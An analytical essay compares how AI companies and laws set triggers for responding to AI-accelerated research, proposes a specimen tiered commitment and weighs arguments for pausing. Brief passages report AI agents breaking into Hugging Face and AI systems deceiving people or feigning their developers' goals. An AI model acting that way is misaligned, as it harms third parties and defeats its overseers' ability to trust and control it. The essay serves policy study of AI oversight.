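In September 2026, OpenAI released figures that bear on this threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and that OpenAI considered that it had built an "automated research intern". This evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI has reached the High level, because an intern who needs direction is less useful than a mid-career engineer, and a count of agent-days doesn't measure the quality of the work.

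A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at the faster speed. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The faster speed must also hold "sustainably for several months", which protects OpenAI against a false alarm from one surprising model. When Anthropic placed the breakpoint two months before Mythos Preview, it got a slope ratio of 4.3. That result would fail OpenAI's test because the ratio is below five and the period is too short.

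This protection comes with a long detection delay. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the 2024 pace, or six generations of models instead of one. The 2024 baseline was also high, because progress on the public measures sped up that year. On Epoch's index, five times the pace after April 2024 would be 78 points a year, or about nine times the pace before April 2024. If progress stayed at four times the 2024 pace, this part of the trigger would never fire.

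An online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes a similar objection and adds that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how long "several months" is. It also notes that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. These are good objections to the speed test. The test for a superhuman research scientist could be met earlier because it doesn't require a period of observation, but the critique says this is also too late, since a model that met it would already be better at AI research than the best people.

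Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress. The corresponding threshold in the September 2025 version covers models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. A further threshold covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. The 2024 version left the company to choose safeguards case by case, as Karnofsky pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment primer. The later version recommends a security level for each threshold and extends safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that can do advanced AI research.

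The table compares the parts of these policies that depend on speed.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 times the baseline | 2 times the baseline | 5 times the baseline | Substantially above the baseline |
| Baseline | Average of 2018–2024 | Expected pace or fastest past pace without significant AI help, whichever is higher | 2024 | Historical rates |
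| Duration | One year, observed or projected | No minimum for the faster pace | Several months | No minimum |
| Cause | Not part of the calculation | Plausibly automated research | The model | Use of the model |
| Judge | The company | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | The company |
| Consequence | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Roadmap goals and outside review; delay depends on competitors | Halt until the company has specified safeguards | Stronger security and a safety review |

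OpenAI requires the fastest progress and has the strictest response, while Anthropic's current trigger can be met much sooner but leads to a milder response. This broadly follows the decision rule in the previous section, since a halt is more disruptive than a review and should require stronger evidence. A single company could use both kinds of trigger, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

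### A level trigger in use

In August 2026, OpenAI's response to a level trigger delayed training and required substantial computing power. The company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release and a continuing hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

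OpenAI acted before it had proof, because its standard was "cannot rule out", which is much lower than "has reached". The other reasons it gave included an incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and rapid progress in its own research. The pace of progress therefore made the response more urgent, although OpenAI did not report crossing its threshold for self-improvement.

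### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic came close to its rate trigger the same month. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company said in its new Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests no longer distinguished between strong models.

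The version that METR received was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

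On the invented index, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year, while a single score is uncertain by two or three points, so no test could distinguish the two speeds. "Not yet by a factor of 2" may have described the central estimate accurately, but it left out the most relevant fact, that Anthropic might already be over the threshold.

Anthropic's public figure also differed from the threshold in its policy. The figure compared its research with what it would have been without AI. The threshold, adopted a week before the report's cut-off date of 15 July, also requires twice the fastest past pace. A company could therefore reach a factor of two on the first comparison but not on the second, as in the example where AI raises the pace from 10 points a year to 20.

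In its 5 November review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. The threshold is an early warning, so models should cross it before the risk is high. The same day, METR published a measured speed-up of 1.9-fold since October 2025, which was too close to two to settle the question either.

The review came out 16 weeks after the cut-off date. If the pace had doubled, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of progress at the old rate in that time. Even with the delay, the review was better than having no outside check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for the February report because its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests.

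If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed in August, the immediate consequences would have been modest. It would have had to get an outside review of a heavily redacted report, which METR carried out anyway, and it would have kept pursuing its existing safety goals. Any delay would have depended on its competitors. The declaration would have mattered mainly as a public signal that a leading company thought a feedback loop might be starting.

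In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or find a way to ignore a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. Anthropic's two revisions between April and July show how easily a company can redefine a threshold as it gets close to it, which makes commitments made in advance less useful. The revisions don't prove Mowshowitz right, since the company published its reasons and the old wording was ambiguous.

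### What the law requires

Laws could make these promises harder to change, but none of the main ones orders a specific restriction when progress beats a forecast.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a response to faster progress. Companies can sign the code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk based on what models can do, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have already reached. They have to justify the estimate and state their assumptions. They must also reassess their safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it has become inadequate, and update it where necessary. A capability that arrives a year early could give them such grounds, because their safeguards may not be ready. But if a company's safeguards are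 already adequate, the code doesn't require it to act just because its forecast was wrong.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not require forecasting. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Faster progress does not count as an incident under the law, though a company might have to mention it in a summary if it increased those risks.

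Amendments made New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similar to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it doesn't limit the pace of AI progress or require a response to a missed forecast.

A law that requires companies to follow their published frameworks could make a company's own trigger based on the pace of progress legally binding, but only if the trigger is in the framework that the law covers. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU that applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond the law. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce a company's promise about the pace of progress.

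The California law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold based on computing power can miss faster progress that comes from better algorithms, and a feedback loop in AI research would probably produce that kind of progress.

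### Proposals to limit or slow progress

In late 2026, the two companies began to discuss shared limits. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a first limit and on what they would have to achieve before exceeding it, such as finding a replacement for the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify a penalty.

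These would be level triggers, applied to general capability instead of one dangerous skill. If the best models are 30 points below such a limit, they will reach it in two years at the old pace, or in one year if the pace doubles. Either way, developers have to stop there until their safeguards are good enough, and nobody has to decide whether a jump was a one-off gain. The speed-up still halves the time to prepare, so developers who misjudge the speed-up face a longer halt and more pressure to abandon the agreement.

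Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It is one of the principles for AI legislation in his second essay on pacing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Another principle is that outside evaluators should work inside the companies with access like that of employees. This would support the speed limit, which is hard to enforce if only the company can measure its speed. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to host would come from several organisations and also report incidents.

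A shared limit also needs a shared scale. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and training rewards them for giving a high probability to the token that comes next. If p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln p over all tokens

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and he expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse. Lower log-perplexity means better prediction. At 0.7, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In favor of the measure, he argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that it works however much of the research AI does.

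Because that range is narrow, small differences in method matter. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well but the second splits it into 10% more tokens, a log-perplexity of 0.70 for the first becomes 0.64 for the second. The second model would appear to have passed through Pachocki's entire range without being any better. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens and testing every model on the same text. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity.

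Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but raised a more basic problem with the score. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, and warns that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep improving the model by other means.

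Recent AI progress supports Kaplan's objection. OpenAI put far more pretraining into GPT-4.5 than into o1, a reasoning model it had released nearly three months earlier, but o1 scored higher on Epoch's index. A limit on perplexity would probably have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

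## How should a trigger be designed?

A trigger for a policy response to faster AI progress has to work with noisy scores that arrive a few times a year. Economists and stock exchanges already use automatic rules on noisy data. One responds only to a lasting change, and another responds to a single sharp move.

### Two precedents

In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule for sending money to households automatically when a recession starts. The rule compares the average US unemployment rate over the last three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous year. A gap of 0.5 percentage points signals a recession. Averaging prevents one odd reading from triggering the rule, since a 0.9-point rise that vanishes the next month raises the average by only 0.3 points. On past data, the rule detected every US recession since 1970 within a few months of its start.

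In July 2024, the three-month average unemployment rate reached 4.13%, against a low of 3.60%. The gap of 0.53 points signalled a recession, but none began that year. Sahm herself had doubted the signal because part of the rise came from new workers looking for jobs, many of them immigrants, rather than from layoffs. If Congress had adopted the payment plan, the government would have paid out about 0.7% of GDP, or roughly $200 billion, in response to a false alarm. Averaging removes noise, but it can't show when a measure rises for a different reason than it used to. AI scores have the same weakness when developers tune their models to the benchmarks.

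Stock exchanges can't wait three months to respond to a crash. American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes until the next day. The breakers were triggered four times in March 2020. Each time, trading stopped and resumed automatically, without anyone having to decide whether the fall was justified.

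China's stock-market circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. Its thresholds of 5% and 7% were close to each other and to the losses on an ordinary bad day, and many observers thought traders sold faster to get out before trading halted. A badly chosen threshold can therefore cause the behaviour it is meant to reduce.

Anthropic adopted a short automatic halt in November 2026. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Dario Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait follows every model that advances the frontier, so unlike a circuit breaker, it doesn't require anyone to detect a jump first.

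### The design choices

A developer needs triggers for both the level of AI capability and the rate of progress. A model's capabilities determine which safeguards it needs now, and the rate of progress determines how soon the next ones must be ready. A developer should never use a rate trigger as a reason to postpone its response to a dangerous capability.

Whether a trigger fires can depend on which index it uses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored 166 on Epoch's general index at its release, which was a record. It scored 170 on mathematics. On software engineering, which matters more for a feedback loop, it scored 164, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

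Perplexity would have been a worse choice in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so a trigger based on them would have missed the speed-up. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast (35% to 75%) as the best open models' scores. If this also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

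Scores also change after publication. By 11 November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Astra at 169 instead of 166. That three-point revision is half the size of the jump in the invented example, so a trigger should compare a model's score only with a trend line from the same version of the index.

A trigger for the whole field and a trigger for each company are both useful. The field-wide trigger ignores a company that is only catching up with the others. The company's own trigger catches it, as it should, because the company's safeguards have to keep up with its own models. The frontier is also crowded. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1 at 166, and that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top spot. It is better to count only record-setting models, because checking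 more models makes a false alarm more likely. If one model in twenty exceeds the prediction band by chance, a rule that checks four record-setting models a year has a 19% chance of a false alarm in that year, while a rule that checks twelve models has a 46% chance.

**A commitment should fix its baseline and breakpoint in advance.** The baseline can matter even more than the breakpoint. The scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include only five records from December 2021 to the end of 2023, and a straight line through them rises by 14.6 points a year. Adding the next four records, set by June 2024, reduces the slope to 8.3. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 was more than ten points below the first line but seven points above the second. A commitment should therefore require a minimum number of records before anyone draws the line, and then keep the line fixed.

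The breakpoint can be the first model whose score jumps. The slope after it should then start from that score, so that the jump doesn't count as faster progress. Because that model stands out partly by luck, the later slope will be slightly too low, so the trigger will raise fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real speedup.

The more burdensome the response, the longer a change in progress should last before triggering it. A single score can trigger a response that imposes little burden. For a more burdensome one, a year of public scores is a reasonable minimum, because estimates of the rate of progress based on a few months of scores are mostly noise. An evaluator who can test unreleased models gets more data and could decide sooner.

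A trigger should not require proof that AI caused the faster progress, because that proof takes too long. Evidence about the cause can still determine which restrictions apply.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic also decides whether it has met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. It told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, whereas Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had.

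In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR policy director Painter (2025) wants outside specialists to check whether a company's tests really establish an upper limit on what its models can do. Painter also expects task-based tests to become too easy for models. Triggers may then have to rely on how staff use AI, or on incident reports.

**When the response lapses.** A circuit breaker always ends by itself, which makes people more willing to have one. Steps that impose little burden can lapse in the same way unless new evidence arrives. But if a halt in training lapses automatically, a developer only has to wait it out, so someone independent should decide whether the reason for the halt still exists.

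### A specimen commitment

The commitment below combines these choices. A "lead" is the distance above a trend line that an outside body has drawn through at least eight records. The line stays fixed until the third step is triggered, when a new line based on the faster period replaces it. Each developer applies the commitment to its own records, and regulators apply it to the records of the whole field.

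| Step | Condition | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jump | One record-setting model has a lead of at least 5 points | Monthly tests, publication of scores and dates of first internal use, outside review | After six months without a second such result |
| 2. Second result | Another record-setting model, from a separate training run, also has a lead of at least 5 points | Tighter security, early work on the next safeguards, 60-day wait before new models do AI research | When reviewers agree that the safeguards have caught up |
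| 3. Confirmed rate change | The slope since the jump is at least 1.5 times the old one, over 12 months of public scores or 6 months of scores that include unreleased models and that outsiders have checked | No larger training runs and no wider deployment until safeguards suit the capabilities expected a year ahead; limits on AI-led research if AI is the likely cause | After six months, unless outside evaluators renew it |

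The second step is designed so that a one-off gain is enough to trigger it, because a lasting lead of five points brings every later capability forward by about four months. Triggering it therefore doesn't require showing that the pace of progress has changed, which is the hardest thing to establish.

The commitment also needs a rule for when competitors refuse to stop. Painter describes an escape clause from the first proposals of this kind. A developer that believes stopping would make the world less safe may continue, but it must tell the authorities that the overall risk is now intolerable and call for the state to intervene. In the sample commitment, the clause would apply only to the third step, because competition doesn't justify skipping tests or outside review.

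### The 2024 speed-up

Run on Epoch AI's scores, with the baseline of nine records up to June 2024, the public version gives these results.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini has a lead of 3.6 points | Nothing fires |
| December 2024 | o1 has a lead of 7.2 points | Step 1 |
| April 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lead of 6.4 points | Step 2 |
| December 2025 | The slope since o1 is 12.1 points a year, 1.46 times the old slope | Step 3 narrowly fails |
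| June 2026 at the latest | With Claude Fable 5, the slope is about 1.6 times the old one | Step 3 |

The first step would have come three months before METR's tentative note about faster progress, and the second while most forecasters were still unsure. The third would have been slow, arriving up to 26 months after the April 2024 breakpoint. It fell short by less than half a point in December 2025, which was a matter of luck, since typical noise of 3 points per record made the slope uncertain by about 4 points a year.

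The same noise could have caused a false alarm. If the pace had stayed at 8.3 points a year after o1, the measured slope would still have passed the threshold about one time in seven. That false-alarm rate is too high for a trigger that halts training. With today's pace of 14 points a year as the baseline, the threshold is 7 points a year above the baseline instead of 4, so the chance of a false alarm falls to about 4%.

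The rule does better in this test than it would have done in 2024. The index did not exist then, and a regulator who drew the line that January from five records would have seen no alarm.

### April to November 2026

On Anthropic's own index, the first step would have fired on 7 April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview with a lead of 5.8 points. That is less than a point over the threshold, and the error bars were large, so it could easily have been a false alarm. The response would have suited that uncertainty. METR's outside review began in August and took eleven weeks. If it had begun on the day of the announcement, it would have ended in late June. METR would have had fewer scores to work with, but it could have repeated the review in the autumn.

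Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above the line in mid-April, but it set no record and would have changed nothing. The second step would probably have been triggered in June by Claude Mythos 5. On METR's later estimate of the trend, a model from early June would have been about nine points above the old line, or nearly six points above it if the gain was a one-off. If the two Mythos models came from the same training run, the second step would not have been triggered until the next record.

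The third step could have fired from early October, six months after the jump. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published in late September, already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR provided the outside confirmation on 5 November, when it estimated 1.9 times. METR's figure includes the jump, which the specimen excludes, but the slope is still 1.63 times the old one in dprkay's version, which has a step at Mythos Preview. So the third step would have fired on 5 November, though not by a comfortable margin. METR's estimate fell as low as 1.1 under some analytical choices, and a rule that required every version to pass would not have fired.

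The trigger for the whole field would have been less active. Astra's first score put it on the trend line in September. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Epoch's September trend line, extended to that date, gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 led by almost exactly the six points in the invented example, and the first step would have fired. The lead may be smaller on a revised scale, because Astra's score had risen three points since its release. Bogaart and colleagues called the jump notable but "just one data point", and the specimen treats it the same way.

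All these dates come from a rule written after the outcome was known, and different thresholds would move them by months. A fair test would be to publish the rule now and see how it does in 2027.

### Could confirmation come too late?

In a fast feedback loop, a trigger could leave little time to respond. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The one who expected it soonest had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. At Anthropic, the third step would have fired 13 months after the speed-up began, which on this forecast is two to fourteen months before a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

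Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will automate research sooner than expected but is less sure that a runaway would follow. Anthropic reached about twice its old pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which counts against the most sceptical economic views. But that shortage could still come later, and Davidson considers an explosive acceleration "far from inevitable". Waiting a year for confirmation would use up some preparation time if Davidson is right, but it may use up most of it if Lifland and colleagues are right.

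No choice of thresholds can remove this problem, because a test that fires within weeks will mostly pick up noise. It is better to have measures that don't depend on detecting faster progress, such as a waiting period after every frontier model, and to keep triggers based on capability level for AI that can do research. The second step also helps, because it would have taken effect at Anthropic about five months before the third.

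### Few releases, and ways to game the rule

A rule that counts only record scores would have about four a year to work with. Regular tests of unreleased models would supply more scores, but two versions of one model provide little more evidence than one, so the specimen rule counts training runs. Access to unreleased models also matters because a company may never release its best model, and results from Anthropic's public models alone could not rule out a one-off gain.

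Developers could also influence the result by delaying a release. The trend line rises 14 points a year, or 4.7 points in four months, so a company that holds back a model six points above the trend for four months reduces its lead to just over one point. Its researchers could use the model throughout the delay. Dating models by first internal use removes the incentive to delay, but it requires an outsider with access to the company's records.

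The choice of benchmarks is harder to police. An outside body could fix the list in advance and keep some tests secret, but tests soon stop being useful and someone has to choose the replacements. The Chinese circuit breaker suggests that a developer close to the third step might rush to start a large training run before the limit applies, so the limit should cover unfinished runs as well as new ones.

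### The case for stopping now

Some critics think the time for new triggers has passed. They propose *retroactive* if-then commitments, in which companies act as though they had made promises several years ago. For example, a company in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their developers' goals. The critics argue that AI has since done these things or come close, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place. They think companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it's unclear whether the system has fully met the old condition.

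The proposal is right that people get used to each new capability and that a company close to a threshold has reasons to redefine it. Asking what a developer would have promised earlier is a good check on this. Sometimes the earlier promise is on record. For example, Anthropic's 2024 policy ruled out training or deploying models without adequate safeguards, and its 2026 policy allows more exceptions.

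Commitments that people imagine they would have made in 2020 are a weaker basis for a pause than commitments they actually made. Anyone choosing the conditions today knows which ones AI has already met, and nobody in 2020 had to state them precisely or accept the consequences. A pause that lasts until researchers agree might also never end. These objections to the method don't show that a pause would be wrong.

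Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues for stopping without referring to old promises. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down doesn't remove the danger and the only safe choice is to stop. Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait almost worthless. If it takes six more generations of models to reach the dangerous level, as he supposes, the waits would add at most 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Even these figures are generous, because older models could keep doing research during each wait.

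In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. Parekh reports that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

The two sides disagree more about how much danger is already present than about the pace of progress. A person who thinks the next few models could be catastrophic sees no need to confirm that progress has sped up, because the potential loss is so large that even a small probability justifies stopping. That person would accept the specimen trigger at most as a minimum requirement for companies that won't stop.

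### The case for waiting for harm

Others would act only once AI has caused serious harm. In the debate over SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, several critics called for "evidence-based policy". According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, they were in effect saying that there was no evidence yet of catastrophic risk, so the law should not address it until there was.

There is a case for basing the trigger on harm. A rising score does not itself hurt anyone, and faster progress can bring better medicines sooner, so a needless halt hurts the people who need them. Harm is also harder to dispute than a slope ratio, and a noisy benchmark cannot set off a rule that responds to harm. The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign showed that officials can do damage by acting on a threat that never arrives.

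Transformer argues that nobody wants the evidence for regulation to come from a catastrophe. It warns that if legislators start only when AI crosses a dangerous threshold and then need another 24 months, the law may come too late. It prefers that governments require companies to write and keep if-then commitments, without yet dictating the details.

Even a policy based only on demonstrated harm would by now have a reason to tighten the rules for testing AI on cyberattacks, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But under such a policy, that break-in would not justify a response to the change of pace at Anthropic.

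People who hold this view could still accept the first step of the specimen, which restricts nothing and produces the kind of evidence they ask for. They would be harder to persuade of the second, though tighter security is also useful against ordinary theft. They would object to the third, but a regulator who needed their support could limit training only after both a confirmed rate change and a serious incident in which a developer's safeguards had failed. On the 2026 record, that stricter version would also have fired in November if incidents at any developer counted, but not if the incident had to be at the company that had sped up and serious enough to satisfy a sceptic.
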